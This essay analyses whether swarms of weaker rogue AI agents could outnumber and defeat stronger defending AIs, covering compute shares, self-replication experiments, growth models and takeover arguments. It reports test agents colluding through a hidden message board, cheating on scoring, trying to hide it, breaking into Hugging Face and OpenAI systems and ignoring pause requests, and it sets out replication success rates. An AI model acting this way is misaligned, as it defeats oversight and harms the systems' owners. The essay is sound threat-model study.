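In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

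Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve and were looking for a way to cheat. They hoped to find out from Hugging Face's systems how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Shared findings drove much of the attack. One agent posted login details it had found exposed on the internet, and the next morning it discovered a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. After a second agent reproduced the weakness and posted the result, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to exploit it. More than 90% of the agents active on the board at that stage joined in.

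The agents also began to divide the work. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the coordinator had inherited the notes of the board's creator, an agent that was running out of its computing budget. Agents near the end of their budgets also took on experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others information.

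Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Nobody tested this by running the same number of agents without the message board. The agents also often got in one another's way. They duplicated work, and one agent ignored requests to pause its programs, which kept blocking a queue that others needed.

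Hundreds of agents also shared a false assumption that none of them managed to correct. They believed that the scoring program would check how they had found each answer, so they spent days looking for ways to hide their cheating. OpenAI reports that its version of the test made no such check. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The attack faded without a fight between agents. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and the agents had found little useful for their goal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion, and that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. Other agents continued to break into OpenAI's internal systems until 19 July, when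 a security alert led OpenAI to stop the test runs. It later locked away the parameters of the model behind most of the activity.

OpenAI could end the episode because it controlled the chips. If a rogue population ran on scattered hardware, no single owner could shut it down. The agents had also recovered quickly from a setback in early July, when OpenAI rebuilt the system that held their messages without realising how important the messages were. They had a new message board on the day the rebuilt system came back.

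The incident provides little direct evidence about how weak agents compare with strong ones, because the agents ran on some of the most capable models. It does show that a group of about a thousand agents can organise itself within days without anyone designing it. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of the others apparently never found the board.

### Whether real attacks gain more from coordination

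Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that the comparison of flaws found per token understates what coordination adds to real attacks. A single agent can find a flaw in one piece of code if it looks there. An attack on an organisation may require several weaknesses in different places, and current models rarely connect such findings unless prompted. One agent can prompt another by asking it to check its part of the system for a particular kind of weakness.

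Anderson also points out that attackers who work in parallel can do more before the defenders respond. Suppose that an attack takes 100 hours of work, of which 10 hours have to happen in order and the rest can be divided. With n agents, it takes

10 + 90/n hours

If the defenders respond after 24 hours, one agent fails and seven succeed. If they respond after 10 hours, no number of agents is enough, and only a faster agent would help. Extra copies therefore help a lot only when defenders respond slowly. Token counts don't capture this effect, because seven agents use at least as many tokens as one.

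The events at Hugging Face support Anderson on both points, since agents combined one another's discoveries and hundreds of them joined within hours. On the other side, the Google and MIT teams of agents did far worse than single agents on tasks whose steps depend on one another, and the weaker models failed to combine their facts. Real attacks include work that divides easily, such as searching many systems for a way in, and work that often has to happen in order, such as moving from one machine to the next. Anderson's argument seems right for capable agents and for slow defenders, but nobody has tested it with agents as weak as the ones in a typical rogue population.

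Anderson also warns that when one copy makes a mistake, others in the same situation are likely to make it too. This is a particular danger for defenders who run thousands of copies of one model, because something that misleads one copy may mislead them all. Anderson recommends that the agents monitoring other agents run on a different model, ideally from a different family.

Coordination also gives defenders something to attack. If they get into a rogue group's message board, they can read its plans or post false findings. In one Anthropic experiment, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 continued to choose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A group of weaker agents that relies on shared findings may therefore be easier to mislead than the same agents working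 alone.

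## Which side would have more copies

In the scenario of 60,000 rogue agents against 3,000 defenders, the weaker side has twenty times as many copies, but this ratio is not guaranteed. The companies that build frontier models also run some of the world's largest collections of AI chips, while rogue agents would have to rent, steal or hijack every chip they use. If the defenders had more copies as well as the better model, the weaker side could not offset the capability edge with numbers.

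The number of copies a side can run follows from its compute:

copies = H × f / c

A side can run fH/c copies, where H is the compute it holds, f is the share it uses for the conflict, and c is the compute each copy needs. With eight Qwen3.5 agents on a server, c was about one H100 for the large version and an eighth of one for the small version. At those rates, the 3,000 defenders need 3,000 H100s and the 60,000 rogue agents need 7,500, so the rogue side has put two and a half times as much compute into the conflict. That could happen even if the defenders held a hundred times as much compute overall, if they used very little of it for defence.

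### What the largest companies hold

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five American AI developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column shows how many frontier copies 1% of that compute could run, assuming one H100 per copy.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (central estimate) | 90% range | Copies on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 17,000 |
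| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 16,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 12,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 10,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 6,000 |

One percent of any of these fleets could run more than the 3,000 defenders in the scenario. The copy counts are rough, partly because a frontier model may need more than one H100 per copy. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the H100-equivalent unit compares chips by how many simple calculations they can do, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit ignores memory, which also affects how many copies fit on a chip.

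The fleets have been growing fast. OpenAI's grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If a rogue population had kept the same number of chips over those two years, its size relative to OpenAI's fleet would have shrunk by a factor of 17.

A lot of compute lies outside these companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google as a whole holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total near 20 million. The five developers in the table use about 6 million between them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together use under 4 million. A rogue population would have to run on the remaining chips. But five American cloud and technology companies own over 70% of the world's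 AI compute, so a few owners could switch off most of the chips that rogue agents might rent.

Defenders already use their chips for other work. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so setting aside 1% for defence would cost about half a billion dollars. Rogue agents also mostly attack organisations that are not AI developers. A hospital, for example, has only as many defending copies as it pays for, however much compute OpenAI has.

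Well-known estimates of how many copies a company could run tend to leave out the share f. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could be repurposed to run millions of instances of it. It also quotes an estimate of about 300,000 copies for GPT-4, each producing ten words per second. These figures are upper limits that a company could reach only by stopping most of its other work.

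### Cheaper copies and what they give up

A side with little compute can still run many copies if each one needs very little. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares open and closed models. One of its tests is a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the developers' listed prices, a full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

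GLM-5.2 was therefore about 1.8 times cheaper than the Claude models, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times cheaper. On shorter tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost 2.5 times less than Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 45 times less than Opus 4.5. The estimates of worldwide chip capacity imply a twelvefold difference, which lies between these figures. Prices are only a rough guide to compute because they include profit margins and discounts, neither of which applies to a rogue population that runs its own copies.

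DeepSeek V4-Pro was cheaper than GLM-5.2 but less capable. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model when it came out. An attacker could make 39 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with GLM-5.2. A rogue population with a fixed budget would therefore have to choose between running the most capable open-weight model and running the most copies.

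AISI found that recent open-weight models perform like frontier models released four to seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 (June 2026) was comparable to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on shorter tasks and to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the simulated attacks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had put the gap at four to eight months, based on outside data.

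Open models show a similar lag in general ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the longer-term trend of 14 points a year, four months would equal less than 5 points, which suggests that the frontier has recently moved faster. The same lag in months can therefore mean a larger capability edge than it did a year earlier.

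AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Tests of a later open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, partly answer that question. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven.

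If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, it would need about eleven attempts to match one attempt by the best of those models, although a single success is too few to measure the rate well. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that took full control, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Extra copies might make up for Kimi K3's lower success rate in the first test, but they may not help at all with full-control exploits in Chrome.

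### An example with a hundredfold difference in compute

Suppose a rogue population has 10,000 H100-equivalents and the defenders have 1,000,000. These numbers are illustrative, although the defenders' total is close to what a single large developer had at the end of 2025. A copy of the frontier model needs one H100 to run, and a copy of the rogue population's model needs a tenth of one.

The rogue population can then run 100,000 copies. If the defenders use all their chips, they can run a million copies and outnumber the rogue agents ten to one. If they use 1% of their chips for defence, they can run 10,000 copies, and the rogue agents outnumber them ten to one.

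More generally, the two sides have equal numbers when the defenders' share is

f = (rogue compute / defenders' compute) × (how many times cheaper the rogue model is)

which here is 1/100 × 10, or 10%. The table shows the number of rogue copies per defending copy for three price differences, close to those AISI found for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and to the one in the example.

| Rogue model is cheaper by a factor of | Defenders use 100% | Defenders use 10% | Defenders use 1% |
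|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 70 | 0.7 | 7 | 70 |

In this example, the defenders outnumber the rogue agents whenever they use all their compute, even if the rogue model is 70 times cheaper. The rogue agents can outnumber them because the defenders also use their chips for other work, so the number of defenders is partly a choice. If the defenders' copies have an effectiveness ratio of 9, the break-even point under the square law is three rogue copies per defender. With 1% of their compute on defense, the defenders face ten rogue copies each and lose. Raising that share to 4% cuts the number to 2.5 and puts the defenders ahead. A company could make that change within hours by taking chips away from research, if it noticed the threat and had permission to act on the networks under attack.

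The example also assumes that every rogue copy takes part in the conflict. A population that pays for its chips needs many of its copies to earn money. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, 70% of rogue agents only earn income and just 3% have destructive goals. If 70% of the 100,000 copies were earning money, the remaining 30,000 would outnumber 10,000 defenders three to one, which is just the break-even ratio under the square law.

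### Where a rogue population would get its chips

METR began to study this problem in 2023, under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan et al., 2025) quotes METR's definition of it as the capacity of AI agents to "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges". The steps METR listed included making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime. METR did not require an agent to steal its own parameters, a step that matters less now that anyone can download a capable open-weight model.

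*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's November 2024 analysis of rogue replication treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. Several developers had already listed the ability to replicate as a warning sign in their safety policies, but Anthropic has since dropped it from the thresholds that trigger stronger security, and OpenAI has moved it to a category that no longer holds up releases.

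Renting is the simplest way to get chips, and the cost is high but not prohibitive. Air and colleagues put the price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so 10,000 H100s would cost $25,000 to $40,000 an hour, or roughly $220 million to $350 million a year. That is $60 to $96 a day per chip. If eight copies share a chip, each copy would have to earn about $8 to $12 a day to cover the rent, which is not much for an agent that can do paid work or commit fraud. It would be harder to find enough customers or victims for 80,000 such copies and to collect the money without anyone freezing the accounts.

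Because renting chips needs little capital, a profitable rogue population could grow quickly. If it earns 10% more than it pays in rent each week and spends the surplus on renting more chips, it grows tenfold in about 24 weeks. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, about 100,000 rogue copies are running by November 2026 and a million by early 2027, though these numbers are guesses. The scenario also argues that a model about as good as a human at many tasks would be so large that the rogue population could not exceed a few million copies. Progress in open-weight models may therefore give the rogue side better copies but fewer of them, unless smaller models improve as quickly.

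Rogue agents could also take over other people's chips. That would cost them almost no money, but they would have to find servers with suitable hardware that they can break into, and then keep control of them.

### Tests of agents that copy themselves

When METR published its analysis, nobody had shown that an AI agent could break into a machine and set up a working copy of itself there. *RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025) divides the problem into parts, with 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters, starting the copy and keeping it running. The five frontier models tested did not pose a credible threat, but they completed many of the parts and were improving rapidly. Pan and colleagues tested the copying step alone, and an open-weight Qwen model completed it in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target machine.

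*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, compared these two studies and called the evidence on autonomous replication speculative. Pan's results were weak evidence that agents can replicate autonomously, and Black's were weak evidence that they can't. Neither study showed agents replicating for long under realistic conditions, where they also have to find resources and avoid detection.

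In two studies from 2026, the agents also had to break into the machines. In May, Air and colleagues had models attack a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of an open-weight model on it. The closed models cannot access their own parameters, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The table excludes attempts that the model refused.

| Model | Type | Attempts that produced a working copy |
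|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight | 0 of 25 (0%) |

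Opus 4.6, the best closed model, succeeded at copying itself more than twice as often as Qwen3.6-27B, the best open-weight one. If attempts are independent, Qwen3.6-27B would need about four to match the success rate of one attempt by Opus 4.6. The ranking of the open-weight models matters more for the number of copies. Qwen3.6-27B did better on this task than Qwen3.5-122B, even though it runs on a single A100, while Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100s, which are newer and faster chips.

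The researchers made the targets easy. Each server had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the agents knew which server to attack. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of their attempts on new targets, and the next generation succeeded in 6%. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts, on average, to produce one successor.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, ran agents built on an open-weight model from 2025 on an isolated network of 33 machines with a wide range of security flaws. In 15 seven-day runs, the agents copied themselves to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. Single attempts to take control of a machine succeeded 44% of the time, but other copies kept retrying the difficult machines. There were no active defenders, and every machine had at least one flaw, so the result is weak evidence of how fast such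 agents would spread through a protected network.

Only five of the 33 machines counted as having chips that could run the model. The agents on the other machines sent their requests to a model running elsewhere. Spreading to a router or an office computer therefore gives a rogue population another place to act from but no more capacity to run the model. The population can occupy many times more machines than the number of full-speed agents that H × f / c allows. In a separate test with real chips, the agents set up a new running model in 69% of 32 attempts.

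### Growth depends on copying and removal, not on size

Let b be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and d the fraction of copies that defenders remove per day. A population of N copies then changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − d) × N

An average copy survives for 1/d days and makes b/d successors in that time, so the population grows only if b/d is greater than one. As in the earlier case of defenders who spend most of their time searching, whether the population grows doesn't depend on its size.

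The table assumes that each copy makes a new one every five days.

| Average survival of a copy | Successors per copy | 1,000 copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 4 | about 90,000 |
| 10 days | 2 | about 20,000 |
| 5 days | 1 | 1,000 |
| 4 days | 0.8 | about 220 |
| 2 days | 0.4 | probably none |

A population of 100,000 would follow the same course with every figure a hundred times larger, so it would also lose more than three quarters of its members in a month if copies survived only four days. The outcome can differ if defenders can remove only a fixed number of copies a day, as in the version of Lanchester's equations with reinforcements. A population above a certain size can then grow faster than defenders remove copies.

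When removal is slow, rogue agents can grow in number even if they rarely replicate. Infections by the Conficker worm disappeared at 37% a year, and at that rate a population of agents would grow if each copy made a successor every two years. AI agents would probably be removed faster, because they need expensive chips whose owners have reason to check on them. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In their tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy with an endless supply of easy targets could make hundreds of others before anyone noticed it. They expect the supply of targets to be the real limit, because few servers on the internet have both suitable chips and a flaw that current open-weight models can exploit.

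Growth also slows as a population runs out of chips. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, the number of infected machines rose at a steady rate at first and then more slowly, as the remaining machines proved harder to take over. If K is the number of copies that all the chips within reach could hold, a simple way to include this is

dN/dt = bN × (1 − N/K) − dN

The population then settles at K × (1 − d/b) copies. If each copy makes a new one every five days and survives for ten on average, the population settles at half of K. In the example with 10,000 H100-equivalents, K is 100,000, so about 50,000 copies would be running. Defenders using 1% of their chips would then be outnumbered five to one instead of ten to one. If defenders cut the average survival time to six days, the population would settle at about 17,000. At five days or less it would die out, even though the chips could hold 100,000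 copies.

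## What each side needs in order to win

A rogue population survives if it copies itself faster than defenders remove it, but doing serious damage or prevailing is harder. These three aims differ in how many places the weaker side has to succeed and for how long.

| Aim | Where the weaker side must succeed | For how long | What defenders must do to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | Any one place | At every moment | Remove every copy and stop new ones from starting |
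| Do damage | Any one place | Once | Stop every attack on anything valuable |
| Prevail | Nearly every place that matters | Until its opponents cannot recover | Keep enough to fight back |

Suppose a rogue population has a 5% chance each month of breaking into each of ten electricity companies. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break-in within a year is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%.

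Suppose that the population controls all ten companies' systems, and that each company has a 5% chance each month of winning its systems back. The chance that the population still holds all ten after a year is 0.95¹²⁰, or 0.2%. An attacker that wants to keep everything it has taken has to stop every attempt to take it back, just as a defender would.

The population could avoid this problem by first defeating whoever would help the companies recover, though that includes the defenders' stronger agents. If this cut each company's monthly chance of recovery to 0.1%, the population would have an 89% chance of holding all ten for a year.

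A single success could also be so destructive that nobody recovers from it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that if a recipe for building a rogue AI became widely available, it would take only one or a few genocidal people to use it.

A population of weaker AIs may try to win despite bad odds. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an AI that expects its operators to delete it loses little by attempting a takeover that will probably fail, and it may also overestimate its chances. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point there about models that know a newer one will replace them within months.

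### A game of many thieves against one

A simple game, proposed in 2024, compares quantity and quality when every success has some value of its own. Alice has N simple agents and Bob has one advanced agent. In each turn, a simple agent has a probability p of stealing one coin, and the advanced agent has a probability q of stealing C coins. On average, Alice's agents steal Np coins and Bob's agent steals Cq, so the two sides are even when

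N = Cq / p

If Bob's agent steals 100 coins nine times out of ten, and each of Alice's agents steals one coin three times out of ten, Alice needs 300 agents to match it on average. The effect of numbers is linear here, as in the fight over a fixed set of machines.

Both sides then average 90 coins a turn, but Alice's total usually stays within about 8 coins of that, while Bob gets either 100 or nothing. Bob can therefore try to steal so much early on that Alice can't pay for her agents. Alice can attack nearly everything Bob owns at once, and a single agent can't protect it all. Neither strategy is better in general, and a mixture of the two may beat both.

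The formula depends on several assumptions that favour one side or the other:

- **No hidden information.** In the game, everyone notices a theft attempt at once. Real intruders can stay hidden for days. Secrecy would help the advanced agent, which could set elaborate traps, but it would also help weak agents survive.
- **Equal speed.** If Bob's agent acts five times per turn, Alice needs 1,500 agents, not 300. If her smaller model runs faster than Bob's, she needs fewer.
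- **Independent copies.** If the successes of Alice's agents have a correlation of 0.3, her average stays at 90 coins, but the typical deviation rises from 8 coins to about 76. She loses the steady income that made the swarm attractive. Her average falls too if several agents go after the same coin, or if Bob repairs the weakness after the first theft.
- **No running costs.** If Bob's agent uses as much compute as twelve of Alice's, equal budgets give her twelve agents, which steal 3.6 coins a turn against Bob's 90. She would need 25 times his compute to keep up.

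In the full version of the game, cooperating agents add their Elo ratings together. Two players rated 1,500 would then play at 3,000, a higher rating than any human champion has reached. The crowd that voted on moves against Kasparov gained far less from working together, so this rule greatly exaggerates the benefit of having more agents.

Counting coins also suits some aims better than others. A population that wants money or wants to do harm can measure its success by adding up its thefts. To win the full game, a player must have no strong opponents left, and the average number of coins per turn doesn't show whether that will ever happen.

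### Outnumbering people and outnumbering stronger AIs

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued in 2022 that AIs would not need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity, because they could win by numbers. His argument, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, has four main steps:

1. Training a model takes far more compute than running it. Using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimated that the compute needed to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.
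2. The copies could earn money to pay for more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, which might bring their number into the billions.
3. They could protect themselves from shutdown. For example, they could recruit people to rent servers for them, or make a company believe that its AIs were still doing their jobs.
4. AIs around the world, including most of those that people would turn to for help, would coordinate against humanity. Karnofsky assumes this for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for other essays.

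If all four steps hold, the conclusion is hard to avoid. But the AIs in Karnofsky's argument are fighting people, who are no more capable than the AIs and can't copy themselves. The argument needs large changes when the opponents include stronger AIs.

The first step then helps both sides, but probably helps the defenders more. The rogue population of 100,000 copies in the earlier example would be thousands of times smaller than Karnofsky's several hundred million. The defenders can also use their AIs to earn money and save compute, starting from a much larger stock of chips. The third step holds up best, because a hidden copy doesn't need to outnumber anyone.

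Whether the weaker population can prevail depends mostly on the fourth step. Karnofsky considers the objection that no single group could win if many companies and governments had AI, because they would balance one another. He replies that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to act together. That reply fails if the strongest AIs stay on the human side. If they change sides, they could probably win without the weaker copies, which would add little. So which side the strongest AIs are on matters more than how many weaker copies there are.

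### The argument for AI police

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expects well-behaved AIs to stop rogue ones, a contest he describes as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, March 2024). He argues that progress will be gradual, so no system will suddenly leap ahead of the rest. He expects many groups to build AI and some to succeed in making it safe and controllable. He also argues that new ideas spread quickly and that people with bad intentions won't have superior technology.

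LeCun had made a stronger claim in a 2019 online exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He argued that a machine designed only to neutralise a hostile superintelligent machine would win every time with similar compute, because specialised machines always beat general ones. The neuroscientist Tony Zador likewise suggested "protector robots" whose only goal would be to stop other robots from killing people.

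Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, called protector robots "frankly terrifying". Bengio took Russell to mean that the protectors would carry weapons and might have the wrong goals themselves. LeCun answered that the protectors would be like police rather than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems. This limit is sensible, but Russell doubts whether powerful AIs would obey such rules.

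The claim about specialised machines has other weaknesses. A rogue population can specialise too, for example in breaking into one common type of server. A specialised defender also doesn't protect a clinic that isn't running one. Even if LeCun's condition of similar compute holds worldwide, it may fail at most of the places under attack.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that even powerful, well-behaved AIs would fail to stop dangerous ones in many scenarios. Attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust the good AIs enough to give them the powers they need, and the defenders may lack resources. After the breach, safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests, which is a small example of the trust problem.

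Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin supports part of LeCun's view in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the scenario lets the leading AI gain overwhelming power while others, who could also use AI to build protections, fall behind. In his argument, the weaker side is defending and only has to stop the leader from winning. Protection against hacking might not be enough, though, if the leader also had far more robots and drones.

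LeCun's premise that rogue AIs won't have better technology than the defenders usually holds when open-weight models face frontier ones. His argument best supports the claim that defenders will prevail, since they need only keep enough capacity to fight back. It is a much weaker reason to expect little damage, because defenders who win every encounter may still arrive after a clinic has lost its records.

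### Hard to remove, unable to take over

Some people who study autonomous replication expect rogue AIs of roughly human ability to be very hard to remove completely but unable to take over. They expect removal to be hard because millions of gaming and data-centre chips are scattered among private owners, and many sellers and rental firms ask few questions. Rogue agents could recruit people to buy chips for them or set up fake start-ups. If they split into dozens or hundreds of cells with different security habits, finding one cell would reveal little about the others. Governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks that work this way.

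Governments and chip makers could keep rogue agents away from most of the world's compute, and the agents' position would get worse as new chips came under closer control. The agents probably couldn't hold even 5% of the world's chips, and surviving on a much smaller share would not give them the power to take over.

Sceptics doubt that a population of rogue agents would matter at all. It would spend much of its effort avoiding detection, and to stay relevant it would have to improve as fast as the leading companies with far less compute. The more agents it ran, the easier it would be to find. This argument is persuasive as long as the leading companies keep advancing. If governments agreed to slow AI development, the rogue agents could catch up, and the fear of that might make an agreement harder to reach. Sceptics answer that governments able to coordinate a slowdown could also restrict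 the rogue agents' access to chips.

A population of AI agents that nobody can remove might become dangerous later. According to *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), a replicating AI "only needs to persist in one place to spread again". Early versions would probably be "very dumb", and society might be able to stop them if they caused enough trouble. But over time, the copies best at hiding and resisting shutdown would survive, so the population would tend to become harder to control.

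For selection to improve a population of copies, the copies have to differ in ways they pass on. Exact copies of a model have the same parameters, but their instructions, notes and tools could differ and be passed on, and agents could retrain their own models. Most changes might also make a copy worse at surviving. Selection is therefore a reason to take a lasting population seriously, but it doesn't guarantee that the population will catch up with the frontier.

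Experts disagree about how close this is. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, who expects that soon nobody will be able to shut down a rogue AI. It also quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compares the environments in such tests to "soft jelly".

### What happens when both sides grow

Better models and more chips will help both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides increase their efforts in proportion. They found that in several kinds of conflict, this growth favors attackers at first and defenders later.

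Their simplest case is a ground invasion. An attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border, and the defender, who doesn't know which, spreads its force evenly. Each point has room for at most one unit of force from each side, where a unit might be a division. To break through, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at that point, and the force that gets through is whatever the attacker has beyond that. The attacker does best by filling as many points as it can. With equal forces, the results are:

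| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Attacking units that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | 0.5 or more | 0 |

When armies are small, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit by concentrating its forces. As both armies grow, the defender fills those gaps and the attacker runs out of room to concentrate.

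Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to stop nearly every attack there. It must also be possible to cover every point. Until every point is covered, attackers must be able to exploit the gaps. The overall attack must fail if it fails at every point, but achieve something if it succeeds at any one of them.

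Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and can get in one another's way. If a defender fires two interceptors at every missile and each interceptor hits 90% of the time, one missile in a hundred gets through. An attack with 100 missiles then lands one hit on average, and an attack with 10,000 lands a hundred. The damage rises as both sides grow, even if the ratio of interceptors to missiles stays the same.

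### A finite stock of software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not. Suppose that a system contains N flaws, and that the attackers find A of them and the defenders D. If the two searches are independent, the defenders have also found a share D/N of the attackers' flaws, which leaves the attackers with

usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

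Neither A nor D can be larger than N. The table gives the number of usable flaws in a system with 100.

| Flaws the defenders find | Attackers find a third as many | Attackers find as many | Attackers find all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 21 | 70 |
| 60 | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| 90 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the two sides find equal numbers of flaws, the attackers do best if each side has found half, which leaves 25 usable flaws. The table also shows that a large population of weak agents helps attackers most when the defenders have found few flaws. If the defenders have found 30, attackers with enough copies to find all 100 have 70 usable flaws, compared with 21 for attackers who find 30. If the defenders have found 90, attackers who find all 100 have 10 usable flaws, compared with 9 for attackers who find 90.

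Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, but the overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of the share found. In Anthropic's test on 15 open-source projects, the communicating group found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. This suggests the group had found a little over half of the flaws that such agents can find, which is close to the point where attackers are best off. The estimate is probably too high, because both searches used the same model and so were likely to find the same flaws.

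Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better when the two sides discover more of the same flaws, because the defenders then repair more of the flaws the attackers know about. They expected that automated tools might increase this overlap. A rogue population running a different model from the defenders' would reduce it. In the search for Windows flaws, GPT-6 Sol missed at least three that weaker models found.

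The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. If programmers add 20 flaws a month and the defenders remove 80% of all existing flaws at the end of each month, the number settles at 25 before each removal and 5 after it, so the attackers always have something to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence can win decisively only if defenders find most of the flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

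A flaw also stops counting in the model as soon as defenders find it. In reality, each organisation has to install the fix, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. For a clinic that hasn't updated its software in years, the number of usable flaws may keep rising no matter how well frontier models search.

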